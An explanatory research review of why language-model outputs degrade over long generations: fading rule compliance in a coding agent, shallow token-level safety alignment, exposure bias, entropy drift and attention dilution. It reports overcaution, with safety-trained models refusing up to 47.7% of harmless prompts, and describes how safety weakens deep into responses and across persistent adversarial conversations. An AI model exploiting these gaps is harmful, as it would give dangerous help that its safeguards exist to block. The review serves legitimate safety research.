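| Analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

The decline is much clearer here for the dashboard and the sidebar, which is good evidence that a changing mix of files didn't cause it. The recovery in the login task is harder to explain.

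In smaller samples, the odds also fell with Claude Opus 4.6 (by 2.9% per function) and on the second codebase (by 6.6%). Claude Opus 4.7 complied more often overall, in 82% of functions, but its compliance fell more steeply. It ran on a newer version of Claude Code with a different reasoning setting, so the model itself may not have caused either difference.

By the time the agent writes a late function, the context also holds the files and tool results it has read, and the model's attention to the original rule may shrink as that text grows. McMillan recommends software that repeats the rule during the session, but did not test it. Results from conversations suggest it could help. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models one constraint to follow for 50 turns, and accuracy fell by 26% on average. When a new constraint replaced the old one partway through, accuracy returned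 to its initial level, although it then often fell faster than before. Models can evidently still follow an instruction they have just received when the context is long.

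## Safety behaviour over the course of a response

In the coding experiment, the agent read its rules from a file. Models mostly learn not to help with dangerous requests through training instead. Developers train a model on examples of refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines such requests without being told to. In 2024, researchers found that this training changes a model's predictions mainly in the first few tokens of a response.

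### Measuring the change at each position

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two open chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. Given the same prompt and the same preceding text, the chat model and the base model each assign a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If P(v) is the trained model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the base model's, then at any one position

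KL = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If training raises the probability of the refusal token from 10% to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the base model already gave the refusal token a probability of 80%, the divergence is only 0.04.

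The comparison requires both models to read the same text, so Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark and paired each with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They measured the divergence at each token of those answers, and in both model families it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

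The chat models would almost never write the harmful answers themselves. When Qi and colleagues gave them only the harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat produced no harmful responses and Gemma produced them 2.1% of the time. The low divergence at later tokens therefore describes how the models would behave in a situation they rarely encounter.

A chat model also differs from its base model in more than safety, since the same training teaches it to hold a conversation and format its replies. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model still favoured more than the trained model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, avoided this problem by comparing a model with itself, with and without an added safety instruction. On the model's own responses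 to 500 harmful prompts, the divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. General chat training can't explain this peak, though the result comes from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

Refusals in newer open models still tend to have recognisable openings. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system that recognises a refusal by its opening words and tested it on seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, all running without a reasoning phase. For responses that were not refusals, the system needed only 1.4 to 3.1 tokens on average, depending on the model, to rule out a refusal. Shallow training would produce recognisable openings, but a thoroughly trained model could open its refusals in the same way.

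### Why later tokens learn so little

Refusals tend to begin with one of a few stock phrases. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues gave such openings to the base models, which had no safety training, to continue. The opening "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin a sentence that way seldom go on to grant the request, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening.

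*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to refuse can change the first token of a refusal much more than later ones. A model gives each possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. For example, 1 − p is 0.95 for a first token that starts at 5%, but only 0.01 for a later token that starts at 99%, so training barely changes the model at the later position. The paper proves more generally that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions, which determines how much training can move them, is at most a constant times √(2ε).

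The measurements by Lyu and colleagues support a weaker claim than the theorem. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions of a refusal, but it levelled off at around 0.5. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible. Even so, the training push at 0.5 is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why the model learns less from later tokens but not why it would learn almost nothing from them.

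Qi and colleagues offer another reason, based on the training examples. People who write example responses don't start giving harmful help and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once no longer writes the harmful text that would be penalised. In both cases the model gets no practice at stopping late, however strong the training signal would be. This seems the better explanation for the low divergence on harmful answers, because such answers are missing from training. Bach and colleagues instead blame gradients that weaken as the context grows, but the context hardly grows over the few dozen tokens in which the divergence drops.

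Safety training protects the later parts of a response less than the beginning, so it does less to stop a model from continuing once it has started to go along with a harmful request.

### Training that reaches further into the response

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the protection by training Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples. In half the training samples, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, the model's divergence from the base model stayed much higher over later tokens.

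Bach and colleagues penalise tokens to which the base model assigns high probability. When they applied the penalty while the model was writing, the divergence between its predictions and the base model's was 10.0 at the start of the response and 6.0 later, compared with 1.8 and 0.5 without the penalty. Some of that increase is automatic, because the penalty pushes the two models' predictions apart. They then used the same idea to train four models, which lost at most 1.2 percentage points on any of five tests of knowledge and common sense.

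Reasoning models need protection over a longer stretch because they may write harmful details in their reasoning before refusing in the answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for assessing the request explicitly, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the two consistent and offering useful advice. On a benchmark that measures the safety of the reasoning, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to a decision. The divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so the method moves the protected stretch but doesn't cover the whole response. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) reports that the divergence is spread evenly with a method that adjusts responses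 without retraining the model, but it tracks positions only up to the 49th token.

Some researchers think training should not cover the whole response. Fu and colleagues argue that imitating complete safe responses disturbs a model's reasoning for little gain, because a few early tokens determine whether it refuses or complies. *EOPSA* (2026) similarly argues for limiting training to certain kinds of token. In its data, safety-related tokens made up 29% of the candidates but accounted for 48% of the total divergence, and training on the other candidates as well damaged reasoning.

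In Fu and colleagues' method, the model writes its own responses, and training moves its prediction for each token towards what it would predict with a safety instruction. Across five small reasoning models, the average reasoning score was 67.9 after this training and 64.8 after training on complete responses that the model had written earlier. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because both methods train on every position and differ in which text the model learns from and how its errors are scored.

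The table gives the effects on usefulness. Most of the harmless prompts look dangerous, which makes them a hard test of excessive caution.

| Method | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Win rate of responses against an older model's | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Bach and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge test (MMLU) | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Sun and colleagues, 7B model | Mathematics, coding and knowledge | 65.5% | 64.8% |
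| Sun and colleagues, 7B model | Harmless prompts refused | 4.7% | 47.7% |
| The same, with extra training on harmless prompts | Harmless prompts refused | 4.7% | 22.3% |
| Fu and colleagues, five models | Mathematics, science and coding | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Fu and colleagues, five models | Harmless prompts refused | 0.7% | 7.0% |

The models lost little knowledge or reasoning ability, but they refused more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues say their method preserves reasoning while keeping such refusals low, but the safety scores reported with their reasoning results match those of the version without the extra training, which refused nearly half the harmless prompts. The version with the extra training still refused almost five times as many as the original model. Fu and colleagues' models also refused more, so depth may not be the cause, and any strong safety training might have the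 same effect.

### Do responses become less safe as they go on?

Low divergence late in a response shows that training changed little there, but it doesn't show that models write more harmful content there. The evidence on that question is indirect.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, gave 12 reasoning models harmful requests and found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. An obvious explanation for this correlation is that carrying out a request usually takes more words than refusing it. Their other results also count against length as the cause. When they made DeepSeek's R1 models skip their reasoning or keep it very short, the responses became safer. But the responses also became safer when they forced the models to reason for longer, up to 10,000 tokens in some cases.

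Jiang and colleagues also judged the reasoning and the final answer separately, which allows a crude comparison of early and late text. On one set of direct requests, 22.4% of the R1 responses had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, and only 1.7% had safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. On a set of more deceptive requests, the shares were 8.1% and 6.5%. Safety improved from reasoning to answer at least as often as it got worse. However, the two parts have different purposes, and the reasoning may include harmful details even when it leads to a refusal.

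In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, then applied it at every token of the model's reasoning about harmful prompts. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, levelled off and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller, so the preceding text matters, but the score fell suddenly at the end of the reasoning rather than weakening gradually with length. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Switching some of them off brought the rate of harmful responses below 10%.

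Models also seem to recognise harmful text better as more of it accumulates. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn at various depths in a response and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at greater depths, but they remained hard to distinguish at the ordinary tokens the model had just written. The information is therefore available late in the response, though the model may not use it. To locate the point where a model decides whether to refuse, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cuts the reasoning after each sentence, lets the model finish it ten times and checks when the outcome stops varying.

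Safety can fall over many turns of conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

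The fall was steepest at the start. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from 90% to 46% over the first five further replies and to 28% over the next 45. If conversations never became safe again after turning unsafe, the chance of a safe conversation turning unsafe would be about 13% per reply over the first five and 1% over the next 45. Conversations can recover, so these figures are rough, but they give no sign that the risk rises with each reply. Replies kept getting less safe even as the classifier judged more of the user's messages to be harmless. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions in the context encourage later ones, but note that a harmless-looking message can still serve the harmful aim. The study didn't include long conversations with ordinary users for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of persistent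 pressure.

No published study appears to measure how harmful content varies by position within a single response to an ordinary request. One of the closest, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), varied the position of harmful sentences in the model's input rather than measuring their position in its response.

Such a study would need long responses to everyday requests and a judge that scored each passage without being shown its position. It would also need to account for subject matter, since an explanation often moves from general remarks to specific, riskier detail. The main obstacle is probably the number of responses required. If one early passage in 10,000 were harmful and the rate doubled in late passages, a researcher would need about 235,000 early passages and as many late ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5%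 significance level.

The evidence that safety declines over the course of a response is much weaker than the evidence that factual accuracy and instruction-following do. Researchers have counted unsupported statements and missed instructions at successive positions within the same outputs, and those counts often rise, though the causes are uncertain. On safety, they have shown that training protects the opening of a response more than the rest, but they have not yet measured whether ordinary long responses become less safe towards the end.

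## First explanation: models are trained on human text but continue their own

A language model learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote, but when it writes a response, it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It could explain every kind of decline described so far, because false claims, missed instructions and concessions to harmful requests all stay in the context and can affect what comes next.

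In teacher forcing, the model makes every prediction from correct text, so it gets little practice at continuing after its own mistakes. When it later writes a response, one mistake leaves it with a context unlike those in its training. This makes another mistake more likely, which makes the context even less like the training text. The longer the response, the more likely the model has already made a mistake, so late tokens are worse than early ones even if they are no harder to write.

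### Copying an expert one step at a time

The same problem arises whenever a machine learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings show what to do in the middle of the lane, because good drivers stay there. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge, where it has few examples to copy, so its next error is likely to be larger.

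Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, showed that teacher forcing is mathematically a case of behaviour cloning, which is learning to imitate an expert's recorded actions. The context is the situation, the next token is the action, and human text is the record of the expert's actions. This let them apply a bound from earlier research on imitation learning to language.

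Say a response has T steps, and the model has a chance e of making an error at any step when everything before it is correct. If errors don't affect later steps, the expected number of errors is eT. In the worst case, the first error makes every later step wrong too. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most e, and that error makes at most T steps wrong. Adding this up over all T steps gives an expected total of at most eT² errors.

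The true worst case is about half of that, because an error at step t spoils only the steps from t onward. Step t is right only if the first t steps are all right, which has a chance of (1 − e)^t, so

expected errors = sum over t from 1 to T of [1 − (1 − e)^t] = T − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)^T) / e

For e = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of errors is 0.1 if they are independent and about 4.9 if every step after the first error is also wrong. Doubling the length to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

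Most real cases should fall between these extremes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests modelling them with two states, on track and off track, and a fixed chance of getting back on track at each step. If that chance is r, then

chance that step t is wrong = e / (e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)^t]

The table shows the results for e = 0.001.

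| | Errors independent | 10% chance of recovery per step | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Expected errors in 1,000 steps | 1 | 9.8 | 368 |
| Chance that step 100 is wrong | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Chance that step 1,000 is wrong | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

If a model never recovers from its errors, accuracy keeps falling for as long as the output continues, but with even a modest chance of recovery, accuracy levels off after the first few dozen steps. Exposure bias can therefore explain a decline over thousands of tokens only if models rarely recover, or if recovery gets harder as the text grows.

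### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, drew a much stronger conclusion from a simpler formula. If each token has a chance e of taking the model outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun argued that the probability of a response being correct shrinks exponentially with its length. He concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. He favours a system that plans its answer in an abstract form, improves the plan and only then turns it into words.

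This is the constant-error baseline applied to tokens. It relies on the same two assumptions, that errors are independent with a constant chance and that the model never corrects itself, neither of which appears on the lecture slide. In an interview from the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that these assumptions describe real systems, especially those that can check their work with a program and try again. Miranda proposes comparing the two models against data but doesn't report any results in the post.

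Even if the assumptions hold, the formula gives only the chance of a run with no errors. It doesn't show that quality declines as the run goes on. For 100 steps, that chance is 90.5% in all three columns of the table, which differ only in what happens after the first error.

The claim that models are doomed also depends on the size of e. With e = 0.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct. With e = 0.00001, the chance is 90%. Current reasoning models regularly reach correct answers after writing 10,000 tokens or more, so either their errors are very rare or they recover from many of them. Both are probably true, since their reasoning often includes a wrong step followed by a correction. This is enough to reject the claim that models are doomed, though errors could still accumulate more slowly.

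### Early measurements

Arora and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. The model continued 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long, up to a length of 512 tokens. The researchers used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia to approximate the human writer. They measured the error at each step as the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, then compared the total with what it would have been if the model had always continued human text.

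The total error grew faster than the length of the text. The total was 61% higher than it would have been if errors had not accumulated when the software always picked the most probable token, and 39% higher when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. A model's score on human text was a poor predictor of this. The score had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per step on human text, but only 0.40 with the average error per step on the model's own text.

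The measured error was much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one, although Arora and colleagues describe its growth as near-quadratic. It was at most 1.7 times the no-accumulation level, whereas the worst-case bound, eT², is T times that level, or 512 times for texts of this length. The stand-in for a human writer is also least reliable in the cases that matter most to the test. When GPT-2 generated the most probable token at every step, it tended to repeat the same sentence over and over. People almost never write like that, so extra training on Wikipedia does little to help the stand-in predict how a person would continue.

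### Entropy drift

Researchers can avoid the need for a stand-in by looking at the model's own uncertainty. If a model gives a token a probability p, its surprise at that token is −ln(p), which is small for expected tokens and large for unexpected ones. The average surprise over human text is the model's log loss. The average surprise over text that the model wrote itself is its entropy. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal:

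average of −ln(p) over the model's own text = average of −ln(p) over human text

Entropy per step is the left-hand side at a single position. In a calibrated model that writes like a person, this entropy should stay about as steady as the log loss on human text.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that four language models were more uncertain about the next word in their own long texts than in human text. This uncertainty can be expressed as an effective number of choices, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the average surprise. GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words on human text, and 61.2 on its own long texts. For the other three models, the increase was between 23% and 66%.

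Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, state a limit on how far this drift can go. Let ε be the model's KL divergence from human text per token, which is a different quantity from the error rate e above. Then at step t, entropy can differ from log loss by as much as

ε + √(εt)

The divergence adds up to εt after t tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in the average of any bounded quantity to a multiple of the square root of the total divergence. For ε = 0.01, the limit rises from 0.11 at the first token to 1.01 at the 100th and 3.2 at the 1,024th.

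This is a simplified version of a bound from Braverman and colleagues. Theirs applies to the average over a text of T tokens and includes the size of the vocabulary, M:

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln(M) + ln(1/ε) / T)

Since entropy per step can never exceed ln(M), the full bound is often too loose to rule anything out. For a text of 1,000 tokens, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.0005. The theory therefore shows that a model can predict each token very accurately and still drift badly, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

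### How a rare token could derail a text

Cao and colleagues built a simple model of why drift might occur and whether more training would reduce it. They hypothesize that a language model has to give some probability to a huge number of rare tokens, so it eventually writes one and can't continue sensibly because it rarely saw that token in training.

In their model, training consists of counting m tokens drawn at random. The frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, so a smaller α means that rare tokens make up more of the text. The model then writes by picking at random from the tokens it has counted. If it picks one that it counted only once, it derails, and from then on its entropy per step is higher by a fixed amount C. Write q for the chance of derailing at each step and H for the normal entropy. Then

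entropy at step t = H + C × [1 − (1 − q)^t], which is about H + Cqt when qt is small

This is the same calculation as the no-recovery column in the table above, with derailing in place of an error.

The chance q equals the share of the training text made up of tokens that occur in it only once. More training text repeats some of those tokens, but it also adds new ones. When m is large, q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). When α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so cutting the chance of derailing to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much text. When α is about 1.1, it takes roughly 10 billion times as much.

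Real models don't choose words independently, and a strange word doesn't usually ruin everything after it. The steady rise in entropy also depends on the assumption that recovery is impossible. Cao and colleagues suggest that the reasoning applies to rare ideas as well as rare tokens, which is plausible but harder to test.

### Tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters

Cao and colleagues then measured drift in open models with about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. For stories and solutions, the model also received the story prompt or the problem. They used 5,000 examples from each dataset and compared the model's entropy per step with its log loss on the human-written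 continuations.

Log loss on human text was flat or fell slightly with position, while the models' entropy per step rose, and the gap between the two widened. A fitted scaling exponent describes how the average gap changes with model size. An exponent of zero means larger models drift as much as smaller ones, and a negative exponent means they drift less.

| Text | Measured α | Predicted exponent | Older families (Pythia, Llama 2) | Newer families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
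|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The exponents were around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times larger has a calibration error about 11% smaller for prose and 50% smaller for code. Size alone therefore does little to stop the drift in prose, although a model 100 times larger may write much better prose in other respects.

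The match between theory and measurement is encouraging but rests on only three datasets, two of which have similar exponents. The formula for q also requires α to be above 1, so the prediction for Wikipedia shouldn't carry much weight. In addition, the theory concerns the amount of training text, while the experiment varied the size of the model. Pythia models of every size, for example, trained on the same data. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because developers finished their training with cleaner and less varied text, but most developers don't publish enough detail to check this.

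The results on rising entropy are good evidence that text becomes less coherent as it goes on, but weaker evidence about false facts or missed instructions. In samples from Qwen2.5 14B, passages with very low entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data, and those with very high entropy were incoherent. Passages in between read well but weren't always sensible. One described a television show that started on 13 August, then placed "the following evening" on 19 August. Texts also scored lower on a measure of resemblance to human writing when their entropy was too high or too low.

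Most of the tests used base models, with tokens sampled strictly according to the models' probabilities. People mostly use models that have had further training, including reinforcement learning, which gives the models some of the practice at continuing their own text that teacher forcing leaves out. The samples were also short, at most 1,024 tokens, whereas the responses requested in LongGenBench were about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long.

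### Remedies and their cost

Most software that runs language models already limits drift by making unlikely tokens less likely or impossible. There are several ways to do this:

- A lower temperature raises every probability to a power above one and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.8, tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% change to about 65%, 28% and 7%.
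- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it would remove the 10% token in the same example.
- Min-p sampling removes tokens whose probability is too small compared with that of the most likely one.

The last three are forms of truncated sampling. All four methods make it less likely that a strange token derails the text, but they also make the text less varied. Cao and colleagues measure this loss of variety by the log loss on human text. People sometimes choose the word with a 10% probability, and a temperature of 0.8 raises the log loss on that word from 2.3 to 2.7. If top-p sampling has removed the word, its probability is zero and the log loss is infinite.

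Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95. Each reduction lowered entropy and raised log loss. The temperature at which the two matched was similar for small and large models, as expected if both drift by similar amounts. This may be why people use similar settings for both.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had a similar effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. It lowered entropy and raised log loss, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy. In Llama 3, tuning instead increased the calibration error, but the researchers suspect a fault in how the software converted text into tokens. These results help explain how assistants can write long, coherent texts even though their base models drift. They also mean that rising entropy may not be what goes wrong in an assistant. A model with too little entropy tends to repeat itself,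 and many of the long outputs in the instruction-following tests were repetitive.

Arora and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of temperature. In GPT-2, errors accumulated least at a temperature of 1.2, with an excess of 25%, and top-p sampling had a larger excess than sampling without truncation (49% against 39%). This is partly because repetition was the main failure they studied, and more randomness reduces repetition. Their error measure may also miss incoherence, since GPT-2 and its retrained copy may make similar predictions after nonsense, which would keep the divergence between them low however bad the text became.

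The loss of variety matters most when a developer wants many different answers, for example to choose the best of 100 attempts or to create training data. The loss is avoidable in principle. Braverman and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature of whole texts, rather than of each token separately, corrects entropy without raising log loss, but this requires summing the probabilities of every possible text, which is impossible in practice. Cao and colleagues proved that a much faster procedure can achieve the same result. It adjusts each token's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the rest of the text after choosing that token. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict this future uncertainty accurately. The procedure is still impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

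*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) made the idea practical by looking only a few tokens ahead and skipping candidates that can't be selected. With a lookahead of four tokens, its method, EPIC, kept average entropy much closer to the target than truncated sampling did. A judge model chose EPIC's stories over those from min-p sampling 58% of the time, and the stories were more varied than those from any other method that produced readable text.

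On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, EPIC got 85.4% right, compared with 79.3% for always picking the most likely token and 74.4% for top-p sampling. The reported scores all fit a sample of 82 problems, which would make EPIC's lead over always picking the most likely token only five problems. Ahmed and Singh didn't report quality by position, so it's unclear whether EPIC helps more at the end of a text than at the beginning.

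### The objection that models recover

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) argued that researchers had overestimated the problem. Its test removes the mismatch and measures how much the text improves. A model continued the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, written either by a person or by the model itself, and the paper compared the next 20 words. If exposure bias is serious, the model should do much better after the human text, and that advantage should grow as the beginning gets longer.

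The advantage was only about 1% on automatic measures of quality and variety, and it didn't grow as the beginning lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Tests with up to 100 words gave similar results. Human raters, who scored the continuations from zero to five, rated quality about 1% higher and consistency with the preceding text about 3% higher after human text, again with no clear trend as the beginning lengthened. The consistency score slightly favored human beginnings over the model's own, because it is harder to be consistent with a worse text.

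The models could also recover from much worse damage. When the researchers shuffled the words of a human-written beginning, the quality of the next 20 words fell by 6% to 10%, but the difference shrank as the models kept writing. Even after a string of random words, the models returned to text with the basic structure of English. He and colleagues concluded that this ability may prevent errors from building up.

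They also give a theoretical reason to doubt that exposure bias is large. Teacher forcing minimises the KL divergence between the distributions of whole human texts and whole model texts, so a model that brought it to zero would write exactly as people do and have no exposure bias. As a model learns how to continue texts, it also learns which texts are common. Exposure bias would be large only if the model most often wrote the kinds of text it continues worst, and training makes that less likely.

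The theoretical argument is right about perfect models but guarantees little for imperfect ones. The bound from Braverman and colleagues allows a large difference over a long text even when the divergence per token is small.

Arora and colleagues reply that He and colleagues' measurements relied on an informal definition of exposure bias, and that errors do accumulate under a precise one. Length seems to be the more important difference. Arora and colleagues followed texts to 512 tokens and Cao and colleagues to 1,024, while He and colleagues stopped at 100. If a text has a 1 in 5,000 chance of derailing at each token and never recovers, then 0.4% of texts will have derailed after 20 tokens, 1.2% after 60 and 19% after 1,024. The increase between 20 and 60 tokens is 0.8 percentage points, hardly more than the random variation of 0.3 to 0.6 points in one of the main quality scores, so He and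 colleagues could easily have missed derailment at this rate.

Their results do count against the worst case, in which every error is permanent, because a model could return to ordinary English after random words. But returning to fluent English is only one kind of recovery. The automatic scores mostly measured whether short runs of words resembled real text, and the raters judged how grammatical, informative and logical a passage was, without checking it against a source. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle can still write a fluent and consistent account of events that never happened. Shuffled words, unlike a plausible false statement, are also easy to recognise as damage, so later researchers planted specific errors in a model's history to see whether more errors followed.

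## Second explanation: attention to the prompt shrinks as the output grows

The model divides a fixed amount of attention between the prompt and the tokens it has already written, so the prompt's share shrinks as the response grows. The model may then lose track of the instructions or source document it should follow. Unlike exposure bias, which begins with a mistake, this attention dilution would affect even a flawless response.

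### How softmax divides attention

To set its weights, an attention head first gives every token in the context a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. If z_i is the score of token i and there are n tokens, then

weight of token i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Each token added to the text increases the denominator of this fraction, so the weight of every existing token falls even if its score stays the same. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Its weight among n tokens is e^8 / (e^8 + n − 1), where e^8 is about 2,981. That is 75% among 1,000 tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000.

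Park, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPDRAFT*, rearrange the formula to separate the score gap from the number of competitors. For a single relevant token, it becomes

ln(weight / (1 − weight)) = gap − ln(n − 1)

Doubling the number of competing tokens halves the odds, but a modest increase in the gap makes up for it. Each time the text gets ten times longer, the gap has to grow by only ln(10), or about 2.3, to keep the relevant token's weight the same. With 10,000 tokens, increasing the gap from 8 to 10.3 would give the relevant token 75% of the attention.

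### The 1/length rule

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, define attention dilution for long generation as a steady fall in the total attention on a fixed-length prefix as the text grows. They studied methods that steer a model by placing a control prefix, such as the phrase "Very positive:", before the prompt. If scores have the same distribution at every position, then on average

prefix's share = tokens in the prefix / tokens in the whole context

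The same rule applies to any fixed prompt. A 500-token prompt would receive 50% of the attention after 500 tokens of output, 11% after 4,000 and 3% after 16,000.

Real attention heads don't score all tokens alike, but the rule holds approximately as long as the average of e^z over the prompt never exceeds some fixed multiple of the average over the other tokens. If the prompt's average stays at 10 times the other average, the 500-token prompt still gets 24% of the attention after 16,000 tokens, but its share eventually falls in proportion to 1/length.

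Yang, Chen and colleagues measured attention to the prefix in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and fitted the curve C/(t + D), where t is the number of tokens written and C and D are adjustable constants. They report a high R² (the share of the variation that the curve explains) but give no number in the text. The outputs were at most 512 tokens, and a curve with two constants can match many smooth declines over such a short range.

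Control over the text's sentiment also weakened as the output grew. With one steering method, a classifier found the requested sentiment in 92.5% of the first halves of 512-token outputs and 74.9% of the second halves. For 256-token outputs, the figures were 94.3% and 91.8%. Exposure bias could also explain this drop, because a text that has drifted from the requested tone is likely to continue that way.

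The 1/length rule also fits some other evidence poorly. GPT-4o mini's short summaries got less faithful towards the end, but they were only about 265 tokens long, while their sources were 7,000 tokens long. Under the rule, the source would still have had 96% of the attention at the last word. In LongGenBench, models followed instructions fairly well for about 4,000 tokens, although a short prompt would have lost most of its share of attention by then. Dilution could explain the LongGenBench result only if models need very little attention to the prompt and fail when its share drops below that level.

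### Why softmax must eventually disperse

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no head can avoid dilution forever. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, then

e^(−δ) / n ≤ weight of any token ≤ e^δ / n

As n grows, both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n. A transformer's scores are always bounded because its vocabulary is finite and its calculations are continuous. Every head that attends to the whole text must therefore spread its attention thinly once the text is long enough. In a small demonstration, a head trained to find the largest of up to 16 items focused sharply on the right one, but its attention spread out as the number of items was repeatedly doubled.

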